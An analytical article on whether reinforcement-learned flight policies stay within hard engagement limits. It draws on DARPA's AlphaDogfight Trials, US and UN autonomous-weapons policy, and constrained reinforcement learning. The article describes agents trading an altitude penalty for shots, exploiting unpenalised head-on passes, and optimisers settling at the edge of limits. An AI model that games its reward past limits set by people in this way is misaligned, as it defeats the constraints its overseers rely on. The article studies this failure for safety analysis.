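# Whether learned control policies stay inside hard engagement limits

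## What a learned control policy is and what an engagement limit is

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a machine observes into commands for its controls. Its behaviour comes from training, whereas an ordinary autopilot follows rules that an engineer wrote. An engagement limit is a restriction that people set in advance on what an armed machine may do, such as a minimum altitude, a boundary on the map or a list of permitted targets. Anyone who puts a learned policy in charge of a weapon needs to know whether it will stay inside such limits. This is harder to establish than it looks, partly because "staying inside the limit" has more than one meaning.

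The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in air combat. In the programme's AlphaDogfight Trials, held in simulation in August 2020, AI agents flew F-16s against one another, and the winner then fought an experienced human pilot. In December 2022, software from the programme flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot on board, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

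### How a policy learns to fly

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent that Lockheed Martin entered. Fifty times per simulated second, the simulator sends the agent numbers for its own position, velocity, acceleration, attitude (orientation), fuel and thrust, and for its opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health. The agent returns four numbers, for aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, which correspond roughly to a pilot's stick, pedals and throttle lever. The simulator then advances the fight by a fiftieth of a second, and the cycle repeats. Each fight is called an episode. In the trials, an episode lasted at most 300 seconds, or 15,000 rounds of observation and command, and ended sooner if either aircraft ran out of health.

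The policy is the rule that connects the numbers coming in with the numbers going out. In the usual notation π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks command a in situation s. In a neural network this rule sits in the weights, the adjustable numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs as they pass through. Each of Lockheed's policies had a single layer of 12,288 units between input and output. (The whole agent had three policies that flew the aircraft and a further one that chose which of the three should fly at a given moment.)

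Nobody sets the weights by hand. Reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error: after each command the environment returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards commands that led to more of it. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, write the goal as finding the policy that will

maximise E[ Σ R(s_t, a_t) ]

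where R(s_t, a_t) is the reward for giving command a in situation s at step t, the sum runs over the episode, and E is the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. Most algorithms also count later rewards for a little less than earlier ones.

In the trials, the reward came from damage. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside its weapon engagement zone, a 2-degree cone extending from the nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was (3000 − d)/2500, where d is the distance in feet, so it rose from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, and dropped to 0 at any closer range. A policy that steers at random will rarely get an opponent into such a narrow cone, so it may receive no reward and have nothing to learn from. The Lockheed team therefore shaped the reward by adding more frequent rewards based on expert knowledge of air combat.

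The algorithm can learn how much reward a command brings only by trying it. Lockheed's algorithm gives the policy extra reward for keeping its choices varied, so that it explores. This exploration includes flying into the ground, which in simulation only requires a restart. That is a large part of why training happens there.

A hard limit is a condition that must hold at every moment, for example that altitude h_t is at least 1,000 feet at every step t. The training objective imposes no such condition, because it is an average of summed rewards. A designer can add a penalty for crossing the limit, but the penalty is just another term in the sum. A policy can still have an excellent average if it crosses rarely, or if crossing gains it more reward than the penalty takes away.

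### Four kinds of limit

Engagement limits vary a great deal in what a machine has to measure to know whether they hold.

Limits on motion cover altitude, distance from other aircraft, and g-force, the acceleration that can black out a pilot or overstress a wing. An aircraft's own instruments supply most of the data, with an accelerometer measuring g-force and an altimeter measuring height. The rule must specify whether height is measured above the sea or above the terrain. Checking separation also requires the position of an aircraft that someone else is flying. The AlphaDogfight Trials set a hard deck of 1,000 feet, below which an aircraft lost the fight, and the simulator reported all positions without sensor error. Even so, knowing an aircraft's current altitude reveals little about whether it will stay within the limit. An aircraft at 1,200 feet that is sinking at 500 feet per second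 satisfies the limit, but at that rate it will reach the hard deck in 0.4 seconds, or twenty commands.

A limit on place and time confines an engagement to a set area and period. Checking it requires a position fix, a stored boundary and a clock. Ordinary equipment can provide all three, although an enemy can jam satellite navigation. Deciding what to check is harder. An aircraft inside the boundary can fire a missile that lands outside it, and a time limit can start at take-off, when the weapon is activated or when the commander gives the order.

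Limits on target class or identity are difficult to apply because no instrument directly measures whether an object belongs to a permitted class, such as tanks or radars, or is one particular ship. Software has to infer this from camera, radar or radio data, and the inference is sometimes wrong. A system can therefore apply its list of permitted targets correctly and still attack something that is not on the list because it misidentified the object. The AlphaDogfight agents did not face this problem because there was only one other aircraft and the simulator supplied its exact position.

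Authorisation to fire depends on a human decision. The machine has to establish whether someone with the right to permit this attack has done so, whether the permission covers this target, and whether it still stands. The permission arrives as a message, so the machine has to check who sent it, what it covers, when it lapses, and whether the radio link that would carry a cancellation is working. Silence on that link could mean that nobody has cancelled the permission or that a cancellation failed to arrive. The trials had no trigger. Pope and colleagues explain that the agent does not actually shoot, and that damage accrues whenever the geometry is right.

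### Where the limits come from

Air combat training rules are largely limits on motion. They keep pilots a minimum distance apart and above a minimum altitude that represents the ground, so a pilot who misjudges a dive loses the exercise without crashing. Rules of engagement are a military command's orders on when, where, against whom and with how much force its units may fight. Most limits on targets, places and permission to fire come from these orders. They change from one operation to the next, which is a problem for a policy trained under one particular set.

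In the United States, both come under the Department of Defense's standing policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the update kept this definition from the 2012 version, that the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, and that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

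The passage most relevant to limits requires tests to ensure that a system completes its engagements within a time frame, geographic area, and other relevant constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. A system that cannot do this has to end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The clause contains no numbers. The area and duration depend on the commander's intention, so somebody has to turn that intention into coordinates and minutes before software can check it. The system also has to detect that it is about to exceed its limits while there is still time to stop, and it needs a working link to ask an operator for input.

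In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of this text within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline in early September. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, 谭 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the government had published no new version by late September. The 2023 text is therefore the current version in late 2026, unless a replacement came out during the autumn.

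Congress may put parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill, finished by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June, that would codify the directive's review process. The bill is also meant to clarify the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition. Operators would need a way to intervene or terminate, and the system would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses is useful because a count of violations leaves them out.

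International rules add little so far. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons and whose members decide by consensus. The 2023 report of the convention's expert group listed engagement limits, on target types and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of operations, among the steps that states should take where necessary. The 2026 talks moved away from detail. On the final day in September, according to 谭's account of a Washington Post investigation, US and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of requirements that systems operate predictably and reliably and that a human review AI-identified targets before a strike.

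The convention's review conference in November then failed to agree on treaty negotiations. Løvold, who supports a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that by half past three in the morning on the last night, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The November decision therefore fixes no permitted targets, area or duration. Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, while most of the participating governments held that the laws of war were not made for automated targeting. Until that dispute ends, specific limits on an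 autonomous weapon will come mainly from national policy and from commanders.

### Three meanings of "respects the limit"

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its policy respects a floor of 1,000 feet.

Saying that a policy stays inside a limit may mean that testers saw no violation. For example, the agent might have fought two hundred simulated engagements without going below the altitude floor. That result covers only the opponents and starting positions tested, and a real aircraft may respond differently from a simulated one. According to DARPA, when Air Combat Evolution's agents moved to the X-62A, the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

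The manufacturer may instead mean that violations are prevented by a wrapper, which is any component outside the policy that can block or change its commands. If a wrapper always pulls the aircraft up in time when it nears the floor, the policy could command a dive into the ground in every fight and the altitude record would still contain no violations. This protection depends on the accuracy of the wrapper's measurements and its model of the aircraft, and it ends when somebody switches the wrapper off.

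The claim may instead be that the policy does not attempt violation, meaning that in any situation it can reach, it never issues commands that would carry the aircraft through the floor if nothing intervened. "Attempt" refers only to the commands and implies no intention. This is the strongest claim about the policy itself and the hardest to support, because it covers situations that nobody has tried. Inspecting the network does not help much. Gorton and colleagues remark that the rationale for a neural network's actions is implicit, so an engineer cannot find the altitude rule by reading the weights. Disconnecting the wrapper in simulation can reveal dives that the wrapper would have corrected, but a clean result shows only that no violations occurred in those tests.

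Official requirements do not always separate these claims. The memorandum that ordered the new directive calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but its definitions of these terms match the claims only roughly. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, which testers can check. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a wrapper does automatically. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, comes closest to describing a policy that does not attempt violations. The clause in Directive 3000.09 on time frame and area applies to the weapon system as a whole. A wrapper that reliably ended the engagement at the boundary would seem to satisfy this clause, even if the policy inside it tried to cross the boundary on every mission.

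A wrapper may be good enough to enforce an altitude floor, since it can use its own altimeter to check the policy against an independent reading. No similar instrument can check whether a target is on a permitted list, so the wrapper has to rely on a classifier too. If that classifier and the policy both mistake a bus for a troop carrier, the wrapper will let the attack through.

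## The limits in the AlphaDogfight Trials and how the agents treated them

Every agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials flew under one hard limit, a 1,000-foot floor below which an aircraft lost the fight. Human pilots follow several more limits in practice combat, most of which the trials left out. The results therefore show how learned policies treated an enforced limit and how they flew without some of the limits that pilots follow.

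### The simulator's rules and the pilots' rules

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the competition for DARPA. An aircraft could lose by going through the hard deck or by taking too much damage from the opponent's gun. If neither had lost when time ran out, the fight was a draw, according to Pope and colleagues.

Once an opponent was inside the gun's cone, damage depended only on distance, whether the shot came from behind the opponent or from straight ahead. A second of firing did 0.4 units of damage from 2,000 feet and 0.96 from 600 feet. If two aircraft fly directly at each other, each at 750 feet per second, they cross the scoring range, from 3,000 feet apart to 500, in about 1.7 seconds. Of the damage available in that time, 36 per cent comes between 1,000 and 500 feet. The gun stops scoring at 500 feet, a third of a second before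 the aircraft would collide.

The published rules do not penalise that collision. Pope and colleagues do not list it among the ways to lose, and *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), which describes the competition from the organisers' side, does not mention a collision rule either. The simulator may have had one that both accounts omit. Under the published rules, though, the only consequence of going inside 500 feet was that neither agent could score.

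The figure of 500 feet also appears in the training rules for real pilots, but for a different purpose. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), dated a month before the final, requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart during air-to-air manoeuvring, and 1,000 feet apart at night, in bad weather and in some student training. It also requires a pilot making a gun attack inside 9,000 feet to stop the attack if the angle from the target's tail exceeds 135 degrees, or within 45 degrees of the target's nose. The simulator's whole scoring range lies inside those 9,000 feet, so every head-on shot that scored in the trials would have broken this rule in a real practice fight.

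The pilots' floor is also higher, at 5,000 feet above the ground for unrestricted manoeuvring. Below that, a defending fighter pilot may turn level or climb but not descend, and the fight stops after half a turn. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), which replaced the 2020 instruction, keeps the 500-foot, 135-degree and 5,000-foot rules.

These distances mainly prevent accidents, but according to the news organisation Center for Public Integrity they also matter in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck an engine. The simulator ended the fight as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, so the winner never had to fly through debris.

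### What Lockheed Martin's reward paid for

Lockheed Martin's agent is the one whose reward is public in full. Its three flying policies had different jobs. The control zone policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, while the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter tried to bring the gun to bear. A policy selector chose among them ten times a second. The final designs of all four had the same altitude penalty in their rewards:

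r_deck = −4 · [1 − S(h, 1/20, 1300)]

Here h is height in feet and S is the logistic function, S(x, α, x₀) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x₀. The midpoint is 1,300 feet, so the penalty starts well above the deck. It is about −0.03 at 1,400 feet and −2 at 1,300. At 1,250 feet, S is 1/(1 + e^2.5), or 0.076, and the penalty is −4 × 0.924, or about −3.7. Below that it levels off, from −3.97 per step at 1,200 feet to −4.00 just above the deck, so sinking through the last 200 feet barely increases the penalty per step.

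The reward for a shot can offset this penalty. When the opponent is within 1 degree of the aircraft's nose at a good distance, the selector earns up to 5 and the conservative shooter up to 3. The aggressive shooter earns more at closer range, with a peak of about 3.7. At 1,250 feet, the penalty is about 3.7 per step, so the maximum shot reward leaves the selector with a net reward of about 1.3, the conservative shooter with about −0.7 and the aggressive shooter with roughly zero. Even with the maximum shot reward, the conservative shooter's net reward is negative below about 1,278 feet, while the selector's stays positive because the penalty cannot exceed 4.

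The reward still favours fighting higher up when the selector has a choice, because the same shot at 3,000 feet earns the full 5. But the penalty fails to keep the aircraft away from the deck when the shot is available only at low altitude, for instance because the opponent has dived.

Going through the deck carries no further penalty in this reward. It ends the episode, so the policy gives up only whatever reward the rest of the fight would have brought. This deters an aircraft that is about to win much more than one that is about to lose. In the rewards of the shooters and the selector, only a firing position earns anything positive. Pointing away from the opponent brings a small penalty at every step, and the selector loses up to 5 for being in the opponent's sights. Under the published formula, a policy with an opponent behind it might therefore improve its total by flying into the deck,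 although the extra reward for varied commands complicates the sum. Pope and colleagues report no such behaviour.

Discounting later rewards weakens the deterrent further. Each step's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, and the flying policies take fifty steps a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one. Only rewards in the next few seconds carry any weight, so the prospect of losing a victory half a minute away does almost nothing to deter these policies from crossing the deck now.

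The team gave the selector an altitude penalty because switching between the three flying policies could take the aircraft too low, even though each had already been trained to avoid the deck. One policy might begin a dive that it would have pulled out of, but the selector might then switch to another that had little training in that situation.

### How often aircraft went through the deck

Before the final, the team tested thirteen versions of the agent. Each fought 100 engagements against each of three opponents: the agent's own first version, and the conservative and aggressive shooters, each flying alone. The starting positions were split almost equally between good, bad and neutral. The counts below are sums of the published results for the three opponents.

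| Version | Agent through the deck, in 300 fights | Opponent through the deck | Agent shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 100 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 95 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 73 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 90 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 84 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 69 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 77 |
| 9a | 3 | 8 | 66 |
| 9b (submitted to the final) | 0 | 8 | 57 |
| 10 (no altitude penalty for the selector) | 3 | 6 | 56 |
| 11a | 0 | 14 | 60 |
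| 11b | 3 | 6 | 55 |
| All, in 3,900 fights | 30 | 86 | 954 |

The agents lost by hitting the deck in 30 of 3,900 fights, or 0.8 per cent, which is a good record given that a shot could outweigh the penalty for doing so. The submitted version, 9b, never hit the deck in its 300 fights, although that is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 per cent. The team chose 9b because it had the most wins minus losses, a score that counts hitting the deck the same as being shot down. A version that hit the deck a few more times but also won a few more fights could have gone to the final instead.

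Version 10's results don't show whether the altitude penalty reduced losses to the deck. Its selector trained without the penalty and it lost three fights to the deck, but versions 9a and 11b each lost three with the penalty. Version 10 also lacked the small penalty for pointing away from the opponent, and its three flying policies had all trained with the altitude penalty. The counts are too small to support a conclusion. Deck losses fell from three in version 9a to none in 9b and rose from none in 11a to three in 11b, though the versions in each pair differed by only one day of training.

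The opponents, all of them also learned agents trained with the same altitude penalty, flew below the minimum altitude 86 times. Counting both sides, an aircraft broke the limit in 116 of 3,900 fights, about 3 per cent. The simulator added no sensor error, so poor sensing caused none of these violations.

The gap between 30 and 86 may be misleading. Version 1 won 58 fights and lost 18 against itself, even though the team flew each scenario from both sides. An agent should roughly tie with itself, and the paper does not explain why this one didn't. Some feature of the set-up may have favoured the side under test, which would make its deck record look better than it was. The total of 116 does not depend on which side crossed the deck.

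The crossings happened partly because an opponent can force them. Pope and colleagues mention in passing that an opponent forcing a substantial number of deck hits during training would show that the agent needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics. They also started a quarter of the training fights with a bias towards low altitude. So the team treated avoiding the deck partly as a skill for the agent to learn, like aiming. As one would expect of a skill, it was usually good enough, but some opponents could defeat it.

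Other teams had the same trouble. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the agents repeatedly crashed into the ground in the early rounds, and that one of the four finalists still crashed three times on the last day, when the teams had been training for most of a year.

These counts may not hold on different hardware. When the team ran identical networks on identical inputs with different graphics processors, the commands differed by about a millionth. Over thousands of steps, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team then rounded the inputs and commands in training. Without such a fix, a policy that stays above the deck on one machine might fall below it on another.

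### Why the agents attacked head-on

In a classic dogfight, a pilot tries to get behind the opponent to shoot without the opponent being able to shoot back. Lockheed Martin's control zone policy had a reward for this, which depended on the angle from the opponent's tail. The two shooters' rewards for aiming depended only on how far the aircraft's nose pointed away from the opponent, with no term for the angle of approach. Predictably, the shooters learned to attack from every side, including the front, as Pope and colleagues point out.

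Only the control zone policy had a penalty for getting too close. The penalty, of up to 2, was meant to stop the aircraft from overshooting its opponent and ending up in front. It applied only when the aircraft was behind its opponent, so it had no effect in a head-on pass.

These passes decided the final between Lockheed Martin and Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. DeMay and colleagues give the score as 16 kills to 4 for Heron and attribute its success to aggressive, highly accurate forward gun attacks. Lockheed's agent often narrowly lost the opening nose-to-nose exchange. It scored 7 per cent more hits than Heron's, but from farther away, so they did less damage. Inside about 800 feet it seemed to break off and manoeuvre for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept closing in.

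Pope and colleagues suspect that their training caused this. They had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten to make practice fights last longer, which made a good position later worth more than immediate damage. Their reward formula may be another cause. In the simulator, damage kept rising as the aircraft closed to 500 feet, but Lockheed's reward for a shot fell to half its full value at 1,000 feet and to less than 2 per cent at 800. The agent therefore had almost no incentive to keep firing through the most damaging part of the pass.

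The organisers, DeMay and colleagues, warn that shaped rewards tend to encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game", and that they restrict the search for the best policy because the developer has already specified part of the answer. APL preferred to train its own agents through a series of progressively harder tasks. Lockheed's shaping seems to have had an unintended effect, and it lost the team points. But it moved the agent towards what a human instructor would want, by making it less eager to press a head-on attack at close range. The incentive to press such attacks came from the game's official, unshaped score.

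Heron's agent followed that incentive much further. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It destroyed 213 computer opponents over the three days and was destroyed 16 times.

Such a pass demands very steady aim. Ben Bell, a machine learning engineer at Heron, said in a live question-and-answer session on YouTube that the agent gave commands about ten times a second, while most competitors seemed to use fifty (Aviation Today, 2020). This made its flying smoother. It also meant that when the agent lined up a shot, its course had to keep the opponent in the cone for the next three seconds. At the closing speed in the earlier example, an agent giving ten commands a second would have about three commands left to avoid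 the other aircraft after the gun stopped scoring.

### The match against the human pilot

On 20 August 2020, Heron's agent fought an Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the service's weapons instructor course, who sat in a simulated cockpit wearing a virtual-reality headset. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the agent won 5–0. The fights began from neutral positions at various altitudes. The agent won the first four quickly, as the aircraft met. In the fifth, Banger survived the opening passes by turning hard out of the agent's plane of motion, but he lost without scoring a hit. Lockheed's agent also beat a weapons instructor 5–0, according to Pope and colleagues, and it too took head-on shots.

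The agents had advantages besides their tactics. They received exact data on both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat, while the human pilot wore a headset, a poor substitute for looking out of a cockpit. Justin Mock, the fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, credited Heron's agent with "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), but limited his praise to "this specific scenario".

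Banger explained the result after the match by saying that the agent was not limited by the training and thinking ingrained in an Air Force pilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The article says a pilot's habits come from following rules such as the 500-foot separation and the restriction on gun angles. Banger flew as the rules prescribe at first, then adapted from round to round. The agent did stay within the g-forces that a real F-16 can withstand, because those limits were built into the simulated aircraft and no command could exceed them.

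### Broken rules or missing rules

Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that other pilots who watched said Heron's passes would have violated training regulations. This is true of the manoeuvre but misleading about the agent, because as far as the published rules show, the game included neither the 500-foot separation nor the ban on head-on gun attacks, so an agent could not learn them from it. Heron could have added these limits to its own training, but that would have meant giving up its best tactic in a competition that scored only kills. The passes are good evidence that a policy will not observe a rule that nobody has put into its training or controls, but they are not evidence that it would ignore a rule included in either.

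The hard deck is the proper test of whether the agents stayed inside a limit, because the game enforced it. Aircraft usually, but not always, stayed above 1,000 feet. The published counts are not enough to tell whether any agent went below it because a shot was worth more than the penalty. Some crossings may have been dives that the policy misjudged, and opponents may have forced others. Lockheed's reward allowed an agent to trade the penalty for a shot, but confirming that this happened would require the flight paths from those fights.

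There is also a case for leaving the training rules out, since they exist to keep pilots alive in practice and an enemy will not follow them. Bell told Sandboxx News that a tactic can frighten human pilots and still be effective. But collisions and debris are as deadly in war as in training, and the game did not penalize either. An agent that had to bring its aircraft home would have had less reason to make the same pass.

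Bell also said that Heron could make the agent more cautious. The agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and to protecting itself, so it would take a head-on pass with a 51 per cent chance of a kill. In a simplified version, with a chance p of killing and 1 − p of dying, the pass has an expected value of p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one half. If Heron weighted the agent's own loss w times as heavily, the value would be positive only when p exceeded w/(1 + w). That threshold is 75 per cent for a weight of 3 and 90 per cent for a weight of 9. No finite weight raises it to 100 per cent, whereas a 500-foot rule would have to forbid the pass at any odds.

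## Why an optimiser settles at the edge of a constraint

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an aircraft did more damage as it closed in from 3,000 feet, but none inside 500 feet. If the game had also included the pilots' 500-foot separation rule, the best permitted distance would have been exactly 500 feet. Every extra foot of clearance would have reduced the damage, and nothing in the objective would have made up for the loss. Wherever reward rises towards a limit, an optimiser that works perfectly will end up at that limit, even if the objective is stated correctly.

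### The price of a limit

Suppose a safety officer sets the minimum distance at 1,000 feet. The problem is then to maximise the damage rate (3000 − d)/2500 while the distance d stays at or above 1,000. The usual method attaches a price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, to each foot of violation and puts everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(d, λ) = (3000 − d)/2500 − λ(1000 − d), with λ ≥ 0

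Flying one foot closer adds 1/2500, or 0.0004, to the damage rate. A penalty of 0.0004 per foot cancels that gain, and the solution is the limit itself, d = 1,000 feet. If the officer had set the limit at 300 feet, it would have made no difference, because the gun does no damage inside 500 feet. The best distance would have been 500 feet and the penalty zero.

Mathematicians call this pattern complementary slackness. At the solution, λ(1000 − d) = 0, so either the multiplier λ is zero or the aircraft is exactly at the limit. If the limit prevents the optimiser from reaching a better score, the solution lies on the limit.

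A policy controls a whole flight, so researchers use a larger version of the same problem, the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the limit separate from the reward. The designer defines a cost C, for instance 1 for every step inside the minimum distance and 0 for every other step, and sets a budget b:

maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ b

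Here γ, usually a little below 1, discounts later steps. The Lagrangian is J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b). For any fixed λ, a policy can train on the adjusted reward R − λC, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out, so ordinary algorithms need little change.

By complementary slackness, λ(J_C(π) − b) = 0 at the solution. If keeping to the budget reduces the achievable reward, the best policy uses the whole budget. With a budget of 25 violating steps per episode, that policy will average 25. Training only approximates the best policy, so the learned policy may average more or less than the budget.

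### A 500-foot limit with an imperfect rangefinder

Measurement error moves the best aiming point only slightly away from the limit. For example, an aircraft might follow an opponent at a distance of its choosing and measure that distance with an error whose standard deviation is 25 feet. (This error is assumed for illustration. Pope and colleagues had exact data, and an aircraft in a real fight can rarely hold a steady distance.) If the aircraft aims for exactly 500 feet, it will be inside the limit half the time and score nothing while there. It does better to aim m feet farther out.

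Giving up one foot of clearance has two effects. It earns 1/2500 more damage per second whenever the aircraft is outside the limit, which has probability Φ(m/25). It also raises the chance of slipping inside, and losing the full damage rate of 1, by φ(m/25)/25. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the height of the bell curve. The best m makes the two effects equal:

Φ(m/25)/2500 = φ(m/25)/25, or Φ(z) = 100·φ(z) with z = m/25

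The solution is z ≈ 2.72, so the aircraft aims about 68 feet outside the limit and is inside it about 0.3 per cent of the time. Over 200 gun passes with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation is about 48 per cent.

The factor of 100 is the damage rate lost at the edge divided by the gain from moving in by one standard deviation. Changing the reward or the sensor changes this factor, and with it the violation rate.

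| Case | Aim, in feet outside the limit | Time inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Damage as in the trials, 25-foot error | 68 | 0.33% |
| Closeness worth ten times more, relative to the loss at the edge | 42 | 4.5% |
| Rangefinder ten times more accurate | 9 | 0.027% |
| Extra penalty of 9 per second for being inside | 87 | 0.027% |
| Extra penalty of 99 per second for being inside | 102 | 0.0023% |

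The commander's limit is 500 feet in every row, but the violation rate varies by a factor of about 2,000 depending on the reward and the sensor. Even a penalty of 99 times the maximum damage rate doesn't bring the violation rate to zero.

With the better rangefinder, the best aim moves in from 68 feet to 9 feet, so much of the improvement in accuracy goes toward doing more damage. If the aircraft kept aiming 68 feet out, violations would practically disappear.

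### What an average constraint permits

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Three of them matter most for engagement limits:

- **Average cost:** E[number of violating steps in an episode] ≤ b
- **Probability:** P(at least one violation in an episode) ≤ δ
- **Every state:** P(violation at step t) = 0, for every t

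A commander who sets a hard limit means the last of these. Much of the research, and the main benchmark, uses the average. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 25 as the standard budget in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In tasks that last 1,000 steps, a policy can meet this budget by violating the limit on 25 steps of every episode, or on all 1,000 steps of one episode in forty. Both average 25 violations per episode, but 100 per cent of episodes contain a violation in the first case and 2.5 per cent in the second.

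A constraint on the average also lets a policy offset violations in some situations with safer behaviour in others. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes a balancing task in which the rewarding movements were also the dangerous ones. Two standard methods satisfied the constraint on average by learning to pursue reward from some starting positions and safety from others. An aircraft policy could similarly offset deep dives from bad starting positions by flying high from good ones. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the same two methods had a violation cost of about 17 on average, but more than 50 in the worst tenth of episodes.

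A small enough average budget does limit the probability of a violation. Wachi and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violating steps. With a budget of 0.01 steps, at most 1 per cent of episodes can contain a violation. A budget of 25 steps gives no such guarantee, because the bound is then above 1 and every episode could contain a violation.

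The conversion can be needlessly strict, because violations come in runs. An aircraft that stays below the floor for one second counts as 50 violating steps. It would then be allowed to do this in only one episode in 5,000, even though the designer would have accepted one in 100.

Discounting undermines the conversion from the other direction, because it makes late violations count for less. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for this effect in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With 500 steps per episode and a discount of 1 per cent per step, the guarantee weakens about thirtyfold, so a policy that meets a 1 per cent target is only guaranteed to keep the probability of a violation below about 30 per cent. A stricter budget can compensate. Mestres and colleagues also tried to constrain the probability directly, but learning tended to stall, perhaps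 because a single yes or no per episode gives the algorithm so little information, and they went back to a cost for each step.

A hard limit fits into this mathematics as a budget of zero. Costs are never negative, so a zero budget means violations never happen. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hard limit as the extreme case in which the budget is zero or the cost infinite. Even then, the best policy keeps no more clearance than it needs. If the rangefinder's error could never exceed 75 feet, the best policy that never violates the limit would aim for 575 feet and leave no margin for a larger error.

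### How the training methods work

The simplest method is a fixed penalty. The designer picks λ before training, and the policy trains on R − λC. Lockheed Martin's altitude penalty was a smooth version. If λ is too low, the policy gains more reward from a violation than the penalty takes away. The policy may avoid the task altogether if λ is too high.

Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to squat without lowering its body below 0.4 metres, and found that a fixed penalty with a well-chosen weight did about as well as their own constrained method. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to find it in advance. In another task, where a small drone had to avoid obstacles, the penalised policy still gave up safety for reward, and raising the penalties made training unstable. *Position* (2025), which argues for explicit constraints, accepts that fixed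 penalties are often a serviceable baseline but objects that they turn a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off.

Some designers use no penalty and end the episode at the first violation, as happened at the hard deck in the trials. Oh and colleagues tried this with a simulated car rewarded for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. The car hit the wall more often during training than it did under any other method they compared, although the collisions became rarer as it learned.

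A learned Lagrange multiplier replaces the designer's guess with an automatic adjustment. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its average cost J_C.
2. Improve the policy on the adjusted reward R − λC.
3. Update the price: λ becomes max(0, λ + η(J_C − b)), where η is a small step size.

With a step size of η = 0.01, a policy that averages 45 violating steps against a budget of 25 raises the Lagrange multiplier by 0.2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier a learned price of violation. Researchers commonly combine the multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, and call the result PPO-Lagrangian.

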